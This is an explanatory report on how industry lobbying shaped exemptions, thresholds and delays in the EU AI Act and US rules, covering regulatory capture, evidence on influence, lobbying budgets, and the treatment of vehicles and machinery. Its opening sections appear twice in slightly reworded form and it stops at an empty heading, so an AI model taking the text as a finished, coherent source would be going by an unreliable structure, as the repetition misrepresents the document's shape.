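# How industry lobbying shaped exemptions and thresholds in AI legislation

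## Exemptions, thresholds and the evidence on who shaped them

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) rarely bind everyone who builds or uses the technology. Legislators write exemptions, which free a product, firm or use from some or all of a law's duties, and thresholds, the numbers above which a duty applies. Companies and trade associations in the European Union and the United States have lobbied hard over both, since a small change in either can determine whether a law applies to them.

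The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models (models usable for many tasks, like those behind ChatGPT). It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a Brussels campaign group that researches corporate lobbying, counted only one model above that threshold, OpenAI's GPT-4. A threshold ten times higher would have barely changed the text of the law, but the extra duties might then have applied to no developer at the time.

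### Four ways to weaken a duty

Exemptions are the easiest to spot because they have to be written down. But not every exemption is a dilution, which means a change that narrows, weakens or delays a duty compared with an earlier draft or law. The AI Act's exemption for military uses does not count as one, regardless of who wanted it, because the European Commission's first draft also left those uses out.

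Thresholds are harder to judge. There is a reasonable case for them, since the fixed costs of compliance weigh most on small firms, and any number will look somewhat arbitrary. This also makes them attractive to lobby over, because changing a number draws less attention than disputing a principle.

A narrower definition can have the same effect as an explicit exemption. In 2023 legislators were discussing a duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI. According to lobbying papers in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), Microsoft wanted the duty to cover only "image, audio and video", and Google only "deep fakes". Either wording would have left out chatbots that produce text.

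Delaying a duty keeps it in the law but moves its start date. The 2026 amendment of the AI Act did this to duties due to start that August. Delay gives companies time to prepare, which they may need, and a second chance to change the rule before anyone has enforced it.

### The AI Act in outline

The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices. High-risk systems must meet the main safety duties, some others need only be disclosed as AI, and most face almost no new obligations. General-purpose models have separate rules.

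A system can become high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring or policing, or because it is part of a product that already has its own safety law. Annex I of the Act lists those product laws in two sections. The Act applies directly to products in Section A, but applies to products in Section B only through later changes to the product laws themselves. In the text that legislators adopted in 2024, toys and medical devices were in Section A, and cars and aircraft were in Section B. Moving a law from Section A to Section B therefore removes a whole industry from the Act's direct application without changing the duties in the Act.

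The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council, where the member governments sit, settled on its version in late 2022, and the European Parliament settled on its own in June 2023. The three institutions then negotiated the final text in closed talks known as the trilogue, and reached a deal in December 2023 after a last session of 36 hours. The Act entered into force in August 2024, with its duties starting in stages. The EU amended it in July 2026 through a regulation known as the AI omnibus.

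The first three versions are public and dated, so anyone can compare them. The trilogue is held in private, and Jascha Bareis argued in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that this secrecy favours well-connected lobbyists, who can follow the talks when citizens cannot.

### Regulatory capture

Critics of industry lobbying often call the result regulatory capture, meaning regulation steered, by design or by habit, towards the industry's interest and away from the public's. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its classic form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and benefit from it, because a state can do things for a firm that the firm cannot do for itself, such as keeping out competitors or fixing prices. A few companies gain a great deal, while the cost is spread so thinly over the public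 that hardly anyone finds it worth fighting. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. He found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks and where railways ran long hauls and so faced less competition from trucks.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), thought that scholars and politicians had come to allege capture too easily. As Goanta, Aletras and colleagues (2023) summarise their definition in *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)*, a captured regulator advances the interests of the industry it oversees, or of another special interest, instead of the public interest. To meet Carpenter's standard of proof, an accuser must say what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. The accuser must also show that the industry intended the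 shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. A rule that happens to suit a company does not meet this standard, as Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) also note in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, drawing on Carpenter.

Stigler's followers mostly had in mind incumbents that want strict rules, such as licences, to keep newcomers out. Later writers added the opposite case, in which an industry works to weaken or prevent rules. Both charges are common in AI policy, and they call for different evidence. When a large developer asks for regulation, it helps to know whether the duty would require anything new of that developer, and on which side of the threshold its smaller rivals would fall. A duty is much more effective at holding back start-ups if it applies to everybody and the large developer already meets it than if it binds only companies with enormous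 training budgets.

The most direct study of these questions in AI is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024). They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most interviewees worked in the United States and a few in the EU or Britain, and none worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each of them a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and remedies policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence through academic research in 10. Information management, such as withholding facts about a model, came up in nine. The social or technical status of industry figures and influence through the media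 each came up in seven.

Most interviewees worried that rules would be too weak or absent. One mentioned attempts to weaken the AI Act by widening its open-source exemption and raising its compute threshold. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and one of those thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Interviewees disagreed about companies that ask for regulation. One expert thought some of these companies sincerely put public safety first. Another, a former congressional staffer, suspected that large firms want their existing practices written into law so that competitors must pay to catch up.

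The study is more useful for identifying the channels of influence than for measuring their effects. Fifteen mentions of agenda-setting show that informed people think it matters, but they do not measure how much any law changed. Showing interviewees a list may also have prompted them to pick from it. The sample was not random, and the interviews predate most of the American laws at issue. Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that it was.

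The interviewees also named 14 different goals that AI regulation ought to serve. This makes Carpenter's standard hard to apply, because its first step is to say what the public interest required. Whether a request caused a change in the text is a narrower question and often easier to answer.

### Lobbying as a source of information

Industry lobbying can also improve legislation. Legislators who write safety duties for machines or language models seldom know how engineers test them, what a test costs or which other laws already require one, but companies do. If a company points out that a draft duplicates an existing duty, the law gets better, even though the company also saves money. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable for this reason, particularly in AI.

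In its discussion of capture, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) stresses the problem that the people who supply the facts also have a stake in the answer. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a cryptocurrency hearing where former senior officials, sent by an exchange to testify, mixed real expertise with points that suited the company.

Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and counted the sources each comment cited. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups had more than twice as many citations as comments from businesses, and comments from trade associations had about 1.7 times as many. Firms therefore do not appear to have overwhelmed regulators with research through public comments. The counts are weaker evidence that firms were not the main suppliers of evidence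 there.

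## Exemptions, thresholds and the evidence on who shaped them

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) rarely apply to everyone who builds or uses the technology. Exemptions free a product, firm or use from some or all of a law's duties, and thresholds set the number above which a duty applies. Companies and trade associations in the European Union and the United States have lobbied hard over both, because a small change in either can determine whether a law applies to them.

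The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models (models usable for many tasks, like those behind ChatGPT). It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a Brussels campaign group that researches corporate lobbying, counted only one model above that threshold, OpenAI's GPT-4. A threshold ten times higher would have barely changed the text of the law, but the extra duties might not have applied to any model at the time.

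### Four ways to weaken a duty

Dilution means a change that narrows, weakens or delays a duty compared with an earlier draft or law. It is easiest to spot in exemptions, because they have to be written down, but not every exemption qualifies. The AI Act's exemption for military uses does not count as dilution, whoever wanted it, because the European Commission's first draft also left those uses out.

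Thresholds are harder to judge because there is a reasonable case for them, since the fixed costs of compliance burden small firms most, and any number will look somewhat arbitrary. This also makes them attractive to lobby over, because a dispute about a number draws less attention than one about a principle.

A narrower definition can have the same effect as an exemption. In 2023 legislators were discussing a duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI. According to lobbying papers in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), Microsoft wanted the duty to cover only "image, audio and video", and Google only "deep fakes". Either wording would have excluded chatbots that produce text.

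A delay postpones a duty without changing it. The 2026 amendment of the AI Act postponed duties that were due to start that August. Delay gives companies time to prepare, which they may need, and a second chance to get the rule changed before anyone has enforced it.

### The AI Act in outline

The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices. High-risk systems must meet the main safety requirements, some other systems need only disclose that they are AI, and most face almost no new obligations. General-purpose models have a separate set of rules.

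A system can become high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring or policing, or because it is part of a product that already has its own safety law. Annex I of the Act lists those product laws in two sections. The Act applies directly to products in Section A, but applies to those in Section B only through later changes to the product laws. In the text that legislators adopted in 2024, Section A covered toys and medical devices, and Section B covered cars and aircraft. Legislators can therefore stop the Act from applying directly to a whole industry by moving its product law from Section A to Section B, without changing the wording of the duties.

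The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council, where the member governments sit, settled on its version in late 2022, and the European Parliament settled on its own in June 2023. The three institutions then negotiated the final text in closed talks known as the trilogue, and reached a deal in December 2023 after a last session of 36 hours. The Act entered into force in August 2024, with its duties starting in stages, and the EU amended it in July 2026 through a regulation known as the AI omnibus.

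The Commission's, Council's and Parliament's versions of the AI Act are public and dated, so anyone can compare them. The trilogue, however, is held in private. Jascha Bareis argued in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that this secrecy favours well-connected lobbyists, who can follow the talks when citizens cannot.

### Regulatory capture

Critics of industry lobbying often call the result regulatory capture, meaning regulation steered, by design or by habit, towards the regulated industry's interest and away from the public's. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its classic form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and benefit from it, because a state can do things for a firm that the firm cannot do for itself, such as keeping out competitors or fixing prices. A few companies gain a great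 deal, while the cost is spread so thinly over the public that hardly anyone finds it worth fighting. Stigler tested his theory partly on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. He found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks and where railways ran long hauls and so had less to fear from trucks.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), thought that scholars and politicians had come to allege capture too easily. Goanta, Aletras and colleagues (2023), in *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)*, summarise their definition of capture as a regulator advancing the interests of the industry it oversees, or of another special interest, instead of the public interest. Carpenter's demanding standard of proof requires an accuser to say what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's.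 The accuser must also show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Showing only that a rule suits a company does not meet this standard. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) also take this point from Carpenter in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*.

Stigler's model is usually read as describing incumbents that want strict rules, such as licences, to keep newcomers out. Later writers added the opposite case, in which an industry works to weaken or prevent rules. Both accusations are common in AI policy, and they require different evidence. When a large developer asks for regulation, it helps to know whether the proposed duty would require anything new of that developer, and on which side of the threshold its smaller rivals would fall. A duty gives a large company much more of an advantage over start-ups if it applies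 to everybody and the company already meets it than if it binds only companies with enormous training budgets.

The most direct study of these questions in AI is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). It draws on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, foundations and advocacy groups. Most worked in the United States and a few in the EU or Britain. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and remedies policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and information management, such as withholding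 facts about a model, in nine. The social or technical status of industry figures and influence through the media each came up in seven.

Most interviewees worried that rules would be too weak or absent. One mentioned attempts to weaken the AI Act by widening its open-source exemption and raising its compute threshold. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and one of those thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. One expert thought some companies that ask for regulation could sincerely put public safety first, but another, a former congressional staffer, suspected that large firms may want their existing practices written into law so that competitors must pay to catch up.

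The study is useful for identifying the channels of influence but less useful for measuring their effects. Fifteen mentions of agenda-setting are evidence that informed people think it matters, but not of how much it changed any law. Interviewees were also shown a list, which may have prompted some of their answers. The sample was not random, and the interviews predate most of the American laws on the subject. Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that it was.

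The interviewees also named 14 different goals that AI regulation should serve. This makes Carpenter's standard hard to apply, because its first step is to say what the public interest required. The question of whether a request caused a change in the text is narrower and often easier to answer.

### Lobbying as a source of information

There is also a serious case for industry participation. Legislators who write safety duties for machines or language models seldom know how engineers test them, what a test costs or which other law already requires one, but companies do. If a company points out that a draft duplicates an existing duty, the law gets better, even though the company also saves money. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable for this reason, particularly in AI.

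*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), in its discussion of capture, stresses the problem that the people who supply the facts also have a stake in the answer. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a cryptocurrency exchange had hired former senior officials and sent them to a hearing, where they mixed real expertise with points that suited the company.

Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and counted the sources each comment cited. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups had more than twice as many citations as comments from businesses, and comments from trade associations had about 1.7 times as many as those from businesses. These results suggest that firms did not overwhelm regulators with research through public comments. They also give some reason to doubt that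 firms were the main suppliers of evidence, but a citation count misses information that only a firm has, such as its own compliance costs, which it can state without citing anyone.

### Three grades of evidence

The weakest grade of evidence is the documented request: a paper, letter or meeting record showing that a firm or association asked for a specific change. During the 2023 trilogue, Meta sent member governments a 134-page table comparing its own wording, article by article, with the positions of the Commission, Parliament and Council. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained and published the table. It shows what Meta wanted, but not whether the request had any effect.

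In a matched outcome, the final text contains what somebody requested, but there is no proof that the request caused it. Governments or officials may have wanted the same thing for their own reasons, or the text may have been a compromise. Matches are also prone to selection bias, because anyone who starts from a finished law and searches a 134-page wish list for similar passages will probably find some and overlook the requests that failed.

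Claims about the AI omnibus can easily go further than a match between lobbying demands and legal text supports. Corporate Europe Observatory and its German counterpart LobbyControl compared the Commission's proposal with the industry's messages. The summary published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *EU digital omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies*, says the Commission "appears to be bowing" to the lobbying. Von Eynern and Schnock go further in *KI-Lobbying im transatlantischen Vergleich* (2026), a paper for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation in Germany, and infer a probable link between rising lobby budgets and the adoption of the industry's demands. They may be right, but the fact that the two happened together doesn't show that one caused the other.

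An attributed outcome is a matched outcome that participants, internal records or copied wording tie to the lobbying. Such evidence is rare. Stanislas Polu, founder of the French AI company Dust, wrote after a dinner with President Macron that he had said something one week and seen Macron announce something based on it the next. Most cases lack such a direct account of cause and effect from a participant, but this one concerns an announcement, and linking that to the text of a law would take further evidence. Participants' accounts also need care because lobbyists like to claim influence and officials like to deny it.

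Each kind of record has gaps. Registers show who lobbies, what they report spending and whom they met, but rarely what they asked for. In the EU's Transparency Register, organisations choose their own category, which distorts the totals, and only those representing their own or their members' commercial interests must state a lobbying budget, according to LobbyControl's *Methodik zu den Zahlen und Daten im EU-Lobbyreport 2024* (2024). LobbyControl also has to remove consultancies from its totals because their clients already report the same money. Daniel Freund, a Green member of the European Parliament who wants a stricter register, says in his statement *From Big Tech to Big Pharma* (2026) that registration is not legally mandatory and that there are no effective sanctions for bad data.

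Released documents show what companies asked for. The Commission and some national governments have to answer freedom-of-information requests about their meetings, but individual members of the European Parliament do not. Sweden, for example, released the trilogue papers from Google and Microsoft. The record is therefore most complete where campaigners asked for documents, and a closely watched company can look more active than one that gets less attention.

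Comparing texts can reveal copied wording, and an odd phrase that appears in both a lobbying paper and a law is strong evidence of copying. This method is less useful for thresholds and delays, which consist mostly of round numbers and postponed dates, with no distinctive wording to trace. Tran and colleagues note that computational studies of US rulemaking have found at best weak associations between what commenters request and what final rules contain.

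### How much lobbying there is

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl add up the lobbying budgets that digital companies and associations declare in the EU register. *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Stieffatre, 2025) gives their totals as €97 million for 2021, €113 million for 2023 and €151 million for 2025. The last figure covers 733 organisations (TechCentral.ie, 2025). Meta spent the most, at €10 million, followed by Microsoft and Apple at €7 million each (Euronews, 2025). Stieffatre attributes part of the rise to the arrival in Brussels of AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that the estimated number of full-time lobbyists on tech policy grew from 699 in 2023 to 890.

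These sums cover lobbying on every digital law, including those on online platforms and competition, and nobody can say what share went to AI. Freund's statement cites a newer and much lower figure of €73 million for the tech sector in 2026. That figure comes from a study that included only companies and associations spending more than €1 million a year, so it does not mean that spending fell.

Corporate Europe Observatory has published two figures for industry's share of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023. *Byte by byte*, published in November 2023, put the share at 86 percent. It counted 97 meetings, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. In March 2024, the group gave a figure of 78 percent. It did not explain the difference, but the most likely reason is that the first count covers part of the year and the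 second all of it. If so, industry's share of the later meetings must have been much lower. If there were 30 of them, for instance, about half would have been with industry. Late entries in the register or a different sorting of organisations could also have contributed. For the year as a whole, 78 percent is the safer figure.

From January to mid-October 2023, Members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI, of which 185 (two-thirds) were with industry. The count leaves out any meeting whose title or subject didn't mention AI. The Commission's figures for 2023 are also incomplete, because only about 400 top officials had to disclose their meetings then. In January 2025 the Commission extended the requirement to around 1,500 officials (Euronews, 2025), so any increase in recorded meetings after that date partly reflects broader disclosure.

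The United States has no federal total for AI lobbying comparable to the €151 million, because lobbyists report their spending as one sum across all the issues they work on. Researchers count lobbyists instead. Wei and colleagues cite a tally by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 percent between 2022 and 2023 and that industry had hired 85 percent of them.

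The large American sums of 2025 and 2026 are for election campaigns. Leading the Future, a network of political committees whose founders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, raised $125 million between August and December 2025, according to von Eynern and Schnock. It backs candidates who oppose AI regulation. A rival network, Public First, supports candidates who favour safeguards, and its co-founder Brad Carson has put its funds at $50 million. Such committees may spend unlimited amounts on campaigns if they do not coordinate with the candidates. They use this money to influence who is elected to Congress, whereas the Brussels budgets pay for lobbying officials already in office.

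## Cars and other vehicles in the EU AI Act

Cars use AI to brake for pedestrians, stay in lane and detect when the driver is falling asleep. The AI Act classifies many of these functions as high-risk but leaves their regulation largely to vehicle law. The car industry has supported this approach since before the Commission proposed the Act.

### How the exclusion works

A carmaker cannot sell a new model in the EU until an authority has certified it, a procedure called type approval. The two main laws governing type approval are Regulation 2018/858, on approving vehicles and checking them once they are on the market, and Regulation 2019/2144, on their general safety. *Annex I* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists them as points 18 and 19 of Section B.

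An emergency braking system that uses AI to recognise pedestrians is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the Act, because it is a safety component of a product that needs a third-party assessment before sale. Type approval counts as such an assessment, according to *AI Act and the auto sector*, a guide by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

Article 2(2) then removes most of the consequences. In the 2024 text, as reproduced in the online archive ETO AGORA, only Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112 applied to high-risk systems in Section B products. None of these requires the maker of the braking system to do anything. Articles 102 to 109 amend other laws, and Article 112 provides for reviews of the Act.

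Articles 107 and 109 provide a substitute for applying the AI Act's high-risk requirements directly to vehicles. Article 107 adds a paragraph about delegated acts to Regulation 2018/858. Delegated acts are detailed rules that a law empowers the Commission to issue. When these rules concern AI safety components, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account" (ai-act-law.eu). Article 109 does the same for detailed rules under Regulation 2019/2144. The Commission must therefore consider the requirements, but it can decide how much of them to put into vehicle law, and it has no deadline.

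The requirements are those in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which cover risk management, training data, technical documentation, record-keeping, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that Section 3 does not carry over. That section contains the duties of companies that supply or use high-risk systems, such as running a quality management system. Article 107 also omits the Act's rules on monitoring systems after sale and reporting serious incidents. Vehicle law has its own rules on some of this, including safety management by companies that make automated driving systems. But when legislators moved machinery to Section B in 2026, they required the Commission to carry over, by August 2028, several of the duties that Article 107 omits.

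The AI omnibus sets 2 August 2028 as the date when high-risk obligations begin for AI in Annex I products, but Article 2(2) still stops Sections 2 and 3 from applying directly to vehicles. ERTICO, a European public-private partnership on transport technology, nonetheless lists vehicle safety components among the systems whose high-risk obligations begin on that date.

The Commission does not appear to have written the requirements into any vehicle rule yet. In March 2026 it adopted two regulations on automated parking, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (European Commission, 2026), using the same powers that Articles 107 and 109 cover. Neither regulation refers to the AI Act, and neither had to, because those articles only began to apply on 27 July 2026. The AI omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*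 (European Parliament and Council, 2026), still describes the change as something that will happen "in due course". A new rule by December would have been fast compared with the second parking regulation, on which the Commission began consulting stakeholders in December 2024, more than 15 months before adopting it.

### What the industry asked for

The earliest request came from CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper dated December 2020, four months before the Commission's proposal. CLEPA supported a general law for high-risk AI and suggested that a system should count as high-risk if it can cause injury or death. For vehicles, it wanted the technical requirements placed in the existing type-approval rules, with no second round of certification, testing or market surveillance. It also wanted future United Nations rules on automated driving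 to count as the AI rules for cars. It argued that comfort functions, entertainment, driver warnings and low levels of automation should not be high-risk, because they leave the driver in control.

CLEPA welcomed the proposal in April 2021. According to the trade news site Just Auto, CLEPA thought the draft went in the right direction by keeping vehicles mainly under their own framework, and said suppliers trusted Parliament and the Council to support this.

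In February 2023, ACEA, the European carmakers' association, signed the *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (Insurance Europe, 2023) with 13 other associations, whose members ranged from software companies to makers of garden machinery. They urged Parliament to avoid overlap with existing legislation and to list only uses that are "truly high-risk". The statement does not mention vehicles, so it is poor evidence of what caused any rule about them.

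The German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) represents more than 650 manufacturers and suppliers. Its paper *Artificial Intelligence Act*, published in July 2023 as the trilogue was getting under way, supports the exclusion and lists 13 points for adjustment, including an exemption for open-source AI.

VDA's press release *European AI Act threatens to complicate development and application of AI* (2023) explains why the car industry cared so much about the rest of the Act despite being exempt. The Act's requirements would later enter type approval, so softening Section 2 in 2023 would also soften the requirements the Commission later had to take into account for cars.

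| VDA's request, July 2023 | Act as adopted in 2024 | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate AI in vehicles through vehicle law | Yes, as in the Commission's first draft | Unchanged |
| Count a part as a "safety component" only if its failure directly endangers people | No. Parts with a safety function also count, as do parts whose failure endangers people or property | Partly. Convenience functions no longer count unless their failure would endanger health and safety |
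| Use third-party checks only where absolutely necessary | The Act's own checks do not apply to AI safety components in vehicles, but type approval does | Clarified for Section A products only |
| Limit human oversight to basic requirements, or allow exceptions for automated driving | No. The general duty stayed, but it can reach vehicles only through vehicle rules | Unchanged |
| Turn several data-quality duties into recommendations | No | No |
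| Allow tests on public roads before full approval | No provision for vehicles | Partly. Member states may allow such tests |

The vehicle-specific route is the only request in the table that VDA got in full, and it was already in the draft. The changes on safety components and road testing came three years after the paper and gave the industry less than it had asked for. VDA wanted access to test schemes to be automatic on request, but the new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow road tests. A state that allows them must notify the Commission of its framework, and each company must agree a test plan with the authorities. VDA also suggested that the car industry could determine which of its components are high-risk, but legislators did not adopt this.

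The request about third-party checks would have changed little for the vehicles themselves. Type approval already involves an outside authority, and Article 2(2) exempts cars from the Act's separate assessment procedure. The 2026 amendment states that makers of Section A products need not choose a third-party assessment merely because a product contains high-risk AI, but cars are in Section B.

VDA had a good technical argument on human oversight. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. But a highly automated car is meant to make constant supervision unnecessary, and a person who could interfere with emergency braking might cause an accident that the braking would have prevented. Legislators kept the general duty, but the vehicle route lets the Commission adapt it. This is close to the sector-specific clause that VDA had proposed as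 an alternative.

### The distracted driver

The definition of a safety component determines which parts of a car are high-risk. VDA illustrated its preferred definition with the example of an in-car voice assistant that malfunctions and gives nonsensical answers. The driver gets drawn into a conversation with it, stops paying attention and steers into oncoming traffic. VDA argued that the assistant should not count as a safety component, because the malfunction led to the crash only through the driver's reaction. It added that existing guidelines on driver distraction already dealt with the problem.

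Under the 2024 definition, a part was a safety component if it fulfilled a safety function or if its failure endangered people or property. The assistant has no safety function, but somebody could argue that its failure endangered the driver. According to Taylor Wessing, it was unclear whether almost any AI function that influences how a vehicle operates could be high-risk.

The 2026 amendment makes the assistant much more likely to be excluded. A part now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The European Parliament and Council explain that the provider determines this purpose. A new Article 6(1a) also excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of things like user assistance, convenience or performance. An assistant that only plays music and answers questions fits this description.

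However, under Article 6(1b), a system still counts as a safety component if its failure "would endanger health and safety". VDA had wanted the text to distinguish between direct and indirect danger, but it does not. A lawyer for an injured motorist could still argue that a faulty assistant is dangerous because it absorbs the driver's attention at 120 km/h. The assistant is probably not a safety component, since almost anything in a car can distract the driver, and the exclusion for convenience functions would mean little if distraction were enough. But an assistant that also controlled the headlights would be a harder case.

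The law still differs considerably from VDA's proposal, as its treatment of drowsiness monitors shows. If a monitor fails to notice that a driver is nodding off and the car crashes, the direct cause is the driver falling asleep. A test that counts only direct danger might therefore not treat the monitor as a safety component. The 2026 definition does, because the monitor's purpose is to prevent crashes. CLEPA had wanted driver warnings excluded too.

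As a side effect, the narrower definition also brings voice assistants that are not high-risk directly under the Act's general rules, because the exclusion in Article 2(2) covers only high-risk systems. These rules are light, and the main one for an assistant is the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

The only evidence that lobbying led to the narrower definition is that CLEPA asked for a similar change in 2020 and VDA did in 2023. But the new definition applies to every product in Annex I, and other manufacturers had the same reason to want it. Parliament and the Council say they changed the definition because the old one was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. They also kept the word "property", although VDA had welcomed Parliament's deletion of it in 2023.

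### Did lobbying create the exclusion?

Existing EU product law is a more likely explanation for the separate treatment of vehicles than lobbying by CLEPA, although CLEPA's paper came early enough to have influenced the Commission's draft and its central request matches Article 2(2). The split between Section A and Section B follows a division in product law that is decades older than the AI Act. For products such as toys, the law sets general safety goals, technical standards supply the details, and manufacturers can often certify their own compliance. For vehicles, EU and UN rules contain the technical detail and a public authority certifies compliance. Duties designed for products like toys do not fit easily into that system, so the Commission had a reason to treat vehicles separately even without lobbying.

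The exclusion also covers the trains, aircraft, tractors and marine equipment in Section B. This breadth would be surprising if car lobbyists had won a favour for their own industry, although the other products' manufacturers may have lobbied too. The wording does not seem to be copied from CLEPA either. CLEPA asked for the AI requirements to be "implemented into the existing sectoral framework", which is a stronger commitment than having the Commission take them into account.

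Lobbying may have helped to keep the exclusion in the Act. During the trilogue, VDA urged Parliament and the Council to keep the vehicle-specific approach, and they did. Showing that the lobbying made a difference would require evidence that legislators had seriously considered dropping the exclusion. VDA's paper suggests they had not, since VDA wrote it after both institutions had settled their positions and, among many complaints, mentioned no attempt to remove the exclusion. The exclusion also does not meet the definition of dilution, because it was there from the first draft.

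### Is type approval enough?

The best argument for the exclusion is that type approval is already strict. An authority must approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it, whereas the AI Act lets many providers of high-risk systems check their own compliance. Some of the Act's requirements would also duplicate existing ones. VDA gives the example of cybersecurity, where UN Regulation 155 already requires extensive measures. The people who write vehicle rules also know more about matters such as braking distances than a general AI regulator does. UN negotiators have been working on a regulation for automated driving systems, and GlobalAutoRegs listed a *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* in May 2026.

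CLEPA also argued that regulators should test whether an automated driving system makes the right decisions, which would reduce the need to explain how it makes them. This works well if the tests are good enough, but a pedestrian detector might pass every test scenario and still miss wheelchair users because its training data contained very few of them. A rule about training data could reveal this gap before a crash.

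Parliament and the Council similarly write in the AI omnibus that the Act's requirements address risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and complement the product laws in Annex I "without duplicating them". If this is right, vehicle law has a gap until the Commission fills it. The industry argues that vehicle law already covers most of these risks, in which case adding requirements for the rest should not cost much.

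The argument for using vehicle law is therefore fairly strong, but it does not explain why there is no deadline for adding the AI requirements to that law. Machinery makers also won the right to follow their own product law, and the Commission has until August 2028 to add the AI requirements to it. There is no obvious reason why this should take longer for cars.

### Caps on driverless vehicles

Some thresholds in vehicle law limit how many driverless vehicles a company can put on the road. Since 2022 the EU has approved driverless vehicles for certain uses under a small-series scheme, which exempts them from some type-approval rules. In return, a manufacturer can register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type per year across the EU.

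The trade association DIGITALEUROPE, whose members include 116 large corporations, has lobbied to lift this cap. In *Embracing the future of mobility* (DIGITALEUROPE, 2025), it asked for unlimited approvals for automated parking in 2025 and for the scheme's other driverless uses by 2026. The Commission had already promised both steps in its action plan for the car industry, but DIGITALEUROPE complained that the Commission had missed its July 2024 target.

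In 2026, the European Commission lifted the cap for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at very low speed, and added technical requirements and test scenarios for that use. It said it lifted the cap because the technology was ready for large-scale use and new UN rules on steering and braking made ordinary approval possible. The cap of 1,500 still applied to robotaxis.

In the United States, federal safety standards are written for cars with a human driver, so a company that builds a car without a steering wheel or pedals needs an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. This cap matters most to companies with purpose-built vehicles, because a company that fits a driverless system to an ordinary car and keeps the controls can avoid it.

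Carmakers and robotaxi developers, including General Motors and Waymo, have lobbied Congress to raise the cap above 2,500. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised it in stages to 100,000, but the Senate never passed it. In July 2026 the Trump administration granted an exemption to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) describes it as the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, and reports that it came with a promise that safety regulations would evolve "as Zoox's technology advances". The administration can rewrite those regulations itself, but only Congress can change the cap, because it is set by statute.

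## Machinery and the 2026 changes to the EU AI Act

In 2026 legislators moved the EU's machinery law from Section A to Section B of Annex I, so most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to high-risk AI in machines. Machinery makers thus won the treatment that carmakers had had since the Commission's first draft. The move was part of the AI omnibus, which also postponed the Act's high-risk duties by 12 to 16 months. Both changes count as dilution because they weakened a law that the EU had already adopted.

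### From "stop the clock" to a deal

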